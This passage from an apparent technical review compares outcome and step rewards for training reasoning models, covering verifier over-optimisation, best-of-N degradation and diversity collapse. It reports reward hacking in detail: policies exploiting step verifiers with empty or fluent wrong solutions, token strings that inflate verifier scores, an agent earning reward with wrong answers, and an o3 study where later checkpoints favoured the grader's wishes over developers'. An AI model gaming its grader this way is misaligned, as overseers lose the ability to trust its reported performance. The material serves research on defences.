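| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as models trained to answer, with much shorter reasoning. They also recovered more often when the team had them continue from reasoning with planted mistakes. Training models to answer did less to improve their checking. It left the smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions at 46%, while training to check raised it to 62%. For the largest model, however, training to answer raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, and training to check raised it to 69.5%. The supposed gap between solving and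 checking may therefore shrink as models grow, but the team didn't test larger ones.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write solutions and to compare them in pairs, because scores for single solutions have no common scale and are often too high for plausible mistakes. Comparing all pairs of 16 solutions would take 120 calls, so the search uses a tournament that mostly pairs solutions with similar scores and needs only 16 to 48 calls. A comparison counts for more when the two solutions' ratings are further apart, so ratings of 9 and 3 get a weight of 0.67, while 6 and 5 get 0.11. Compared with ordinary outcome-based training, joint training improved results with this kind of selection by 7–9%, and single answers to programming problems by up to 8.7%.

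A model finds errors more easily when it can see the reference solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains the model to give the same feedback without the reference. If each solution needs four separate judgements, training requires five times as many passes through the model. *FABSVer* (2026) avoids this by having the model write its solution and its verdict in one pass. These methods keep the advantage of outcome labels, but they bring back part of the verifier that R1 left out.

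### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An outcome reward credits every token in a correct answer, including those in dead ends. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, argues in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that developers therefore can't conclude that the model has learned a sound process. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answering a physics question about two pairs of magnets said that two facing south poles attract, yet it chose the right option and would have earned full reward.

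Supporters can reply that luck averages out over many rollouts, as it does for step A in the example problem. This reply works only if correct steps lead to correct answers more often than wrong steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves a version of this claim. If the correct steps have a large enough advantage, the model learns them in a number of updates that grows with the square of the reasoning's length. Otherwise, it can converge on wrong steps. In the earlier variant where A is valid but clumsy and B contains an error that the policy usually corrects, outcome rewards favour B.

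*FAPO* (2025) found that correct answers with flawed reasoning persisted at a steady share throughout training. They helped early on, when the policy could rarely write a fully correct solution, but probably held it back later by reinforcing guesses and skipped steps. The paper proposes penalising these answers, which requires a way to detect the flaws.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so the policy learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in 85% of groups, and at a 5% success rate, in 44%. Kambhampati concludes that GRPO needs a base model that already guesses well.

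DeepSeek's experience largely supports him. Early runs with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful gains on AIME, and substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A later run with Qwen2-Math-7B did reach 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version, so size isn't the only factor. Imitation worked better for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of outcome-based training, while one fine-tuned on R1's solutions scored 72.6%. Imitation still requires a larger model that can find the solutions.

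*Learning from Failures* (2026) introduces CIPO, which gives the policy one of its own wrong answers to correct and rewards the result. If seeing the failed attempt raised the success rate from 1% to 5%, the share of groups with at least one success would rise from 15% to 56%. CIPO improved on strong baselines across 11 benchmarks. It also raised the chance that at least one of several answers was correct, which suggests that the policy could solve problems it couldn't solve before. CIPO can't help when all the policy's corrections fail too.

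### Tasks without an answer key

Even a test suite can reward the wrong thing. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes random errors from persistent ones. If a checker randomly gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, a correct program still earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so training can still favor correct programs. If the tests always miss a particular bug, a program with that bug earns as much as a correct one, and more training doesn't help.

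Many tasks have no exact checker. DeepSeek found that a language model could reliably compare short answers with a reference but could not reliably judge long or open-ended writing. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to extend outcome rewards to such tasks, in which a model researches the question, gathers facts, constraints and common mistakes, and writes a rubric from them. But a language model still has to judge answers against the rubric, so the reward loses the reliability that made the case for outcome rewards strong.

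DeepSeek also left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning data because their correctness was hard to determine. Ten months later, Shao and colleagues, also at DeepSeek, reported that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and approved proofs with obvious flaws. The team trained the proof verifier described earlier for this reason.

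## Whether a step verifier survives being optimised against

Any learned verifier gives high scores to some bad answers. Search selects high-scoring answers and reinforcement learning trains the policy to write them, so both increasingly favour bad answers that the verifier overrates. Most researchers accept this, but they disagree about how much answers really improve before it happens. Supporters of search and step rewards expect a large improvement, and think a developer can stop optimising in time or repair the verifier. DeepSeek's team expected too little improvement to justify the trouble, and left step verifiers out of R1's training.

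### How the true reward rises and falls

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the *gold* model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller *proxy* reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

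Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, or about 147 samples.

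| Samples | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, stopping early loses little, since 16 samples already give 90% of the best possible gain. Continuing to 60,000 samples loses a third of it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

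For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls back to zero at 55. A small improvement in the proxy can move this peak a long way. Lowering β to 0.45, for example, shifts it to a KL divergence of 11.5. The two methods can't be compared by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same gain. Plotted against the proxy's score, their curves are much more alike, and reinforcement learning reaches a slightly higher peak.

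Larger proxies had a lower β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping training early.

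For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse on unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score, so more selection still helps.

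### What later work changed

The reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the formula fit with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

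Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In an idealised model where the true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, they prove that the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, the logarithm is 6.4, so the ceiling stops rising once the KL divergence passes 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 17%.

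The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. The team selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and didn't run reinforcement learning. If the same rule holds for step labels, which nobody in this line of work has tested, adding labels from rollouts will only slightly increase the gain available from optimising against a verifier.

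### Two step verifiers as the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested step verifiers directly in *Reward Under Attack*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with a step verifier's score as the only reward. One run used the last step's score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success after each step. The other used the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error and had done well on ProcessBench.

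Both runs failed. With the Skywork verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem out of 30. With the Qwen verifier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no error, so its lowest step score was perfect.

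The Skywork policy wrote elaborate wrong solutions. To measure how much of its reward came from wording, the team rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing cut it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. In a separate test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork verifier's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the policy had probably found particular phrases that raised the verifier's scores. The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because it could have come from a plausible structure or any other feature of wrong solutions that rephrasing leaves in place.

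Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. With 100 added tokens, the small Skywork verifier's average score on eight solutions rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised its average on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. These strings typically included connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The 7-billion-parameter Skywork verifier's average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models resist optimisation better.

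The paper concludes from these results that current step verifiers detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning, but its own measurements are more mixed. When the team changed the numbers in a question but not the solution, the Qwen verifier's score fell by 0.85 on average and the Skywork verifier's by 0.45. The scores would not have fallen if the verifiers measured only fluency. Both verifiers were much worse at detecting a missing question. The paper also reports that Skywork detects solutions paired with the wrong question while Qwen misses them, but the average drop in score was larger for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

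The training runs are an extreme case because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solves almost no AIME problems. Its reward can rise only if it moves from low-scoring wrong answers to high-scoring ones. Outcome rewards would also have taught it little, since most groups of answers would contain no correct one. The experiment shows that these verifiers have errors and that ordinary reinforcement learning finds them quickly, but it doesn't show how much a policy would improve before finding them if it trained on problems it can often solve.

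Other results suggest that the gain can be large. Setlur and colleagues' step rewards clearly beat outcome rewards on MATH, where their policies often succeeded, and the ScalePRM policy improved a lot once a format check had blocked its exploit. The AIME runs are still relevant to the case for step rewards, because a policy learns nothing from outcome rewards on problems where every attempt fails, and those are the problems where step rewards look most useful.

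### Why more samples can make answers worse

Best-of-N doesn't change the policy's weights, so it can't train the policy to exploit the verifier. It can still select a sample that exploits the verifier by chance, and this becomes more likely as the number of samples grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

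In the earlier example, the policy answers correctly 42% of the time. Suppose that 1% of its answers are wrong but get the highest scores from the reward model, which ranks every correct answer above all other wrong answers. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the sample contains at least one correct answer and none of these high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability $0.99^N-0.57^N$.

| Samples | Success |
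|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 7 | 91% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

A reward model that misjudges one answer in a hundred would score very well on an ordinary test, but here, using it to choose among 256 samples gives far worse results than taking a single sample.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N can degrade in this way once N passes a critical value. It also proves that, in the worst case, any selection method falls short of the reward of the better policy it is trying to match by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers, and $C$ is the better policy's *coverage*, which is how many times more likely its answers are under that policy than under the base policy, on average.

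In the example, the policy chooses the best first step, C, only 10% of the time. A policy that always chose it would have a coverage of 10, and a solution with two such choices would have a coverage of 100. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the shortfall in the worst case is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{100\times 0.01}=0.25$, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1. The rarer good answers are, the less we can infer from a small average error about the reward model's reliability on them.

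Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N and several related methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. A developer who finds a peak therefore knows it is the only one. They call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it doesn't imply that the true reward must fall.

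Tree search may be more exposed to verifier errors than best-of-N, because it scores many more candidates and can act on an error at every step. Suppose a beam search scores 64 possible steps in each of ten rounds, and one step in 1,000 is wrong but gets the top score. If these errors are independent, such a step appears in a given round 6% of the time and somewhere in the search 47% of the time. The final answer may still be right, because the beam also keeps other partial answers. There is little direct evidence, though beam search seemed to exploit the reward model more than best-of-64 in Xie and colleagues' chatbot test.

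### Hedging and pessimism

One remedy is to select less aggressively. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method, finds the setting where the true reward peaks, using a set of answers that have both proxy and true scores. In the example above, that setting would be seven samples. The true scores could come from a stronger judge that is impractical to run on every question, because the developer needs them only once, for calibration.

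HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-N*, which picks each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. If three answers score 3, 2 and 0 and λ = 1, it picks the top one 70% of the time. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N, and at λ = 0 it picks uniformly at random. A third option, *best-of-Poisson*, draws the number of samples at random. It has one setting to tune and comes very close to the ideal KL-penalised policy.

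In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the proxy was wrong only for the answers it scored in the top 5%. The best value of λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with roughly 50 or more samples. With trained proxies, hedging reached the peak of the curve without the later fall. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore it.

Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism needs no true scores for calibration. It limits how much selection can raise an answer's probability above the base policy's, and does so more strictly than a KL penalty. An answer that becomes 100 times as likely counts as 100 in the average that this method penalises, but only as $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ in the KL divergence. They prove that the method achieves the best possible guarantee and that its performance doesn't degrade as N grows. On GSM8K, unlike best-of-N,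 it did not get worse with more samples.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that such a limit is too blunt because it holds back all unusual answers, including good ones. They instead penalise each answer separately. A small network learns to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical answers. At decoding, a large prediction error is a sign that the answer is unlike those on which the reward model is reliable, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

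| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests and prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But on the two unfamiliar tests, the program did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model. The penalty seems to have helped there by reducing the influence of a poor reward model, and a better reward model might have given a different result.

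Pessimism also has a drawback that these averages don't show. In the running example, the policy rarely takes the best first step, so a penalty on unusual text could remove the steps that search is meant to find. All these experiments scored whole answers, so a step verifier would need to be tested separately.

### An agent that earned more by answering worse

Hand-written step rewards can fail in the same way as learned ones. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching documents. Its reward was the answer's overlap with the correct one (F1) plus a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

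At step 500 of training, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, exact matches had fallen to 19.9%, although the training reward had climbed to about 0.50 and the measure of grounding in the documents was about 88%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong, truncated answers. Verma doubled the maximum length, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000, which only the held-out test revealed.

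The agent could earn the behaviour rewards with a wrong answer. Verma's fix was to multiply them by a gate that depends on the answer's F1 score $f$:

$$R=f+f\,\sigma(f)\,a,$$

where $a$ is the sum of the behaviour rewards and penalties and σ is the logistic function. If $a=0.4$, a completely wrong answer used to earn 0.4 and now earns nothing, while a correct one earns 1.29 instead of 1.4. The exploit no longer pays.

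In follow-up runs, training without the gate did worse but didn't always collapse. Training with F1 as the only reward collapsed by about step 600. For this agent, rewarding outcomes alone was no safer than rewarding behaviour without requiring a correct answer. The gate also can't help on tasks where almost every answer scores zero, because it then blocks the behaviour rewards too. These lessons come from a project run on one or a few GPUs, not from a controlled study.

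### When the policy has learned about its grader

In the cases so far, the policy found exploits by trial and error. A more capable policy might instead find them using what it knows about how developers score its answers. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for such a tendency in OpenAI's o3. They took versions of the model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Using synthetic documents, they taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which preference its behaviour followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried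 the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The tendency may depend on the model or on how much reinforcement learning it has had, and two training runs aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as aiming for whatever earns reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. A trick that works on one task is reinforced only by training on that task, whereas reasoning about the reward can be reinforced on every task. In the model, such reasoning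 can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

This matters for step verifiers because a policy that reasons about its grader could look directly for the verifier's weak points. But o3 and Olmo 3 were trained on verifiable rewards, so replacing a learned verifier with outcome rewards doesn't remove the tendency to reason about the grader, though it does leave the policy fewer errors to exploit.

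### Which defences have evidence behind them

**Taking the lowest step score** prevents good steps from making up for a bad one, and the token attack on the Qwen verifier failed against this rule. However, the added tokens lowered the wrong solutions' scores, so it may simply have been a poor attack. Ordinary reinforcement learning defeated the same rule within 100 steps. Giving zero to any response without a final answer would block the empty opening sentence, but not an elaborate wrong solution.

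**Retraining the verifier.** A verifier retrained on the policy's latest outputs can learn to reject new exploits. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward. In the reinforcement learning example above, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 3.24 at the same total distance. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add across rounds, and the team didn't test it. PRIME and DeepSeekMath-V2 both updated their verifiers and improved their policies, but neither result isolates the effect of the updates.

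A program can score each answer with several verifiers and use the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, though one found that they didn't eliminate it. The benefit depends on whether the verifiers make different mistakes. If half of the traps in the best-of-N example fool every verifier and the rest are caught, the highest success rate rises from 91% to 95%, and success with 256 samples rises from 8% to 28%, so the decline is slower but still severe. The Skywork and Qwen verifiers failed in opposite ways, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining them but didn't try it.

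There is better evidence for checking the outcome as well as the steps. Verma's gate removed a known exploit, and in the agent experiment with Qwen3.5-4B described earlier, step and outcome rewards together beat either one alone. A wrong answer can't earn the full reward, however good its steps look. But the step verifier can still favour bad reasoning among correct answers, and the method needs tasks with checkable answers.

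Using an exact checker for every step is the strongest defence, because an invalid step gets no reward however often the policy tries it. AlphaProof's training against Lean is the main evidence for this. However, most of the requests that RLHF covers have no such checker.

### An experiment that could settle it

The existing studies differ in their policies, verifiers and problems, so they can't show which use of a step verifier keeps it reliable longest under optimisation. A fair test would use problems that have exact answers and that the policy solves between 20% and 60% of the time before the test begins. Researchers would hide the answers from the verifier and use the same verifier in best-of-N, in tree search and as a training reward. A policy trained on outcome rewards with the same compute would be the baseline. They would plot true accuracy against the verifier's score, since KL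 divergence doesn't compare methods fairly, and continue each run until accuracy fell. People would also judge a sample of the reasoning without knowing which method produced it, because bad steps can still lead to a correct final answer.

Repeating this experiment with larger policies would show whether the peak comes earlier as policies improve, which Gao and colleagues couldn't establish with only two policy sizes. Separate runs with retrained verifiers, ensembles and outcome gates would show how much each defence helps. If accuracy with step rewards peaked well above the outcome-trained policy's, and developers could find that peak with a small set of hidden answers, DeepSeek's objection would mainly concern the extra resources required. If accuracy fell before matching the outcome-trained policy's, even with a retrained verifier, the case for step rewards would be limited to problems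 where outcome rewards provide no training signal.

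## Whether the trained policy and the search fit each other

Even with a reliable verifier, RLHF and search can interfere with each other. RLHF changes what the policy writes, which changes the candidates the search receives and how accurately the verifier scores them. If a developer then trains on the results, the search also changes the policy's training data.

### Optimising the same reward twice

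The ideal RLHF policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is called an exponential *tilt*. Search does something similar during decoding. Aouad and colleagues note that soft best-of-N uses the same exponential reweighting, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) treats ordinary best-of-N as an approximation to it.

Suppose training used reward $r_1$ with penalty $\beta_1$, and a search then tilts the trained policy by $r_2/\beta_2$. The result is

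$$\pi_{\text{search}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{trained}}\,e^{r_2/\beta_2}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_1/\beta_1}\,e^{r_2/\beta_2}\;=\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\Big).$$

The normalising constants don't depend on the answer, so they combine into one. Training followed by search is therefore equivalent to tilting the reference policy once by the sum of the two scaled rewards. If both use the same reward and the same β, the combination equals training with β/2. Adding search then halves the effective β without retraining, even if the developer chose β to avoid reward hacking.

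In the problem with three first steps, the tilt acts only on the first step, with that step's chance of success as its reward and β = 0.5. After the first step, the policy continues as before. One tilt multiplies the probability of A by $e^{0.4}\approx 1.5$, of B by $e^{1.4}\approx 4.1$ and of C by $e^{1.8}\approx 6.0$, before normalising. The last two rows of the table use a faulty verifier that gives A a score of 1 instead of 0.2.

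| Training reward | Search score | Starts with A | Success | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% | 0.42 | 0 |
| Correct | None | 33% | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Correct | Correct | 13% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Correct | Overrates A | 43% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Overrates A | Overrates A | 79% | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With correct scores, the second tilt helps, although it more than triples the KL divergence. With the faulty verifier, search undoes part of the gain from training, and success falls from 0.58 to 0.53. The KL divergence also falls, because the reference policy already favoured A, so a developer who monitored only KL divergence would miss the damage.

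*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a bad trait is more common among high-reward answers, it spreads as either RLHF or best-of-N gets stronger. When either method is applied weakly, the increase is proportional to the reward gap between answers with and without the trait, times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trait's original frequency. For the same reward gap, a flattering trait found in half of all answers therefore grows about 25 times as fast at first as one found in 1% of them.

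*WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions by browsing the web. When a reward model chose the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred the new model's answers only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. The team suggested that both methods exploited the same reward model and that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, but didn't test these explanations separately. In PPO-MCTS, however, search still helped a great deal on the sentiment task after extended PPO training. The reward for that task measured one simple property of short texts, which probably left less room for harmful errors.

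A search can avoid the second tilt by penalising drift from the original reference policy, as PPO-MCTS does when it has the reference policy and β. At the exact RLHF optimum, the penalised score $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every option. In the example, it is 0.50 for A, B and C after one correct tilt. A search that uses this score therefore can't improve on an ideally trained policy and can only make up for training that stopped short of that optimum.

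Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, offer another remedy, called DeRa, which resets the strength of training at decoding:

$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{\lambda}.$$

This is the policy that ideal training with β/λ would have produced, so λ = 2 reproduces the double tilt. A developer who plans to add a search can start from λ = 0.5 to allow for the search's own tilt. In practice, DeRa mixes the two models' raw scores for each next token, which is an approximation and doubles decoding time and memory. When the team asked a 7-billion-parameter chatbot how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but its sentences became less coherent.

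### When helpfulness and correctness disagree

The two rewards often measure different things, with $r_1$ learned from human preferences and $r_2$ supplied by a step verifier. The two values of β then determine the rewards' relative weight, even if no one chose that weighting. At $\beta_1=0.1$ and $\beta_2=0.5$, one point of preference reward counts as much as five points of verifier score.

A step verifier that checks only for mistakes will accept a correct answer even if it is useless. Truthfulness scores have the same limitation. The WebGPT team tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored truthfulness and informativeness separately. GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which counts as true but uninformative. Shortening WebGPT's own answers accidentally left about 3% of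 them empty, and those counted as truthful too. Conversely, people may prefer an answer that is persuasive but wrong. The team warned that its training encouraged the model to pick references that labellers would find convincing, even when those references didn't reflect the evidence fairly.

The table compares three ways of combining the scores for three imaginary answers. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

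| Answer | Correctness | Preference | Plain sum | Correctness × 10, plus preference | Preference, if correctness is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | **10.10** | 0.10 |
| Appealing, with an error | 0.50 | 0.95 | **1.45** | 5.95 | 0 |
| Correct and clear | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 9.50 | **0.50** |

*Weighting* selects the correct and clear answer if correctness counts between 1.125 and 4 times as much as preference. This range varies from prompt to prompt, so a fixed weight will favour evasive answers on some questions and appealing but wrong ones on others.

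*Gating* counts preference only when an answer's verifier score passes a threshold, much like the gate that stopped Verma's agent from earning rewards for wrong answers. The outcome depends heavily on the verifier's scores near the threshold. If the verifier scored the clear answer 0.75 instead of 0.90, only the evasive one would pass.

Training under a *constraint* maximises preference while keeping average correctness at or above a limit, usually by adjusting the weight during training until the average complies. Individual answers can still fall below the limit. With a limit of 0.8, a policy could write the appealing wrong answer a quarter of the time and the correct one otherwise, since 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8.

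*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* combines several generative reward models with a softer veto, a *logarithmic opinion pool*, which raises each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. If two equally weighted judges give an answer 0.9 and 0.01, the pooled value before normalising is $\sqrt{0.9\times 0.01}\approx 0.09$, while a plain average would be 0.46. In R1, DeepSeek instead reduced the conflict by applying the helpfulness reward only to the final summary and only late in training.

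### Fewer branches to choose from

A search needs candidates that differ, but RLHF makes answers more alike. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that KL-penalised RLHF and DPO greatly exaggerate the majority's preference. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers that the reference policy writes equally often, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln 1.5. Developers typically choose β, the weight of the KL penalty, between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the preferred answer $1.5^{10}/(1+1.5^{10})\approx 98\%$ of the time.

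According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure comes from maximising average reward, and the KL penalty only opposes it. Its remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the policy learns to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the example, the policy would choose A, B and C 11%, 39% and 50% of the time instead of always choosing C. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty gives every option a nonzero probability if the reference policy does, but a search that draws 64 samples will almost never find a branch with a probability of one in a million.

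Researchers usually measure the loss with *pass@k*, the share of problems a policy solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 3% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16.5% to 40%, while pass@64 falls from 93% to 53%. Pass@k is an upper limit for best-of-N because it counts a problem as solved whenever any attempt is correct, as if an exact checker picked the answer.

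Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with outcome rewards did better at small $k$, but their base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at $k=128$. Lucky guesses didn't explain the result, since among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. The team concluded that training made the policy better at finding reasoning it could already produce but didn't add new kinds of reasoning.

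Verma's book, *What Broke & Why*, reaches the same conclusion from a run with Qwen3-14B, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. This is weak evidence because the pass@64 scores correspond to 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may come from a single problem.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@k can hide real learning. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yet the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% on a problem would also fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so some of these may have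 been rare successes rather than new abilities. The stronger evidence is that training only on problems with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

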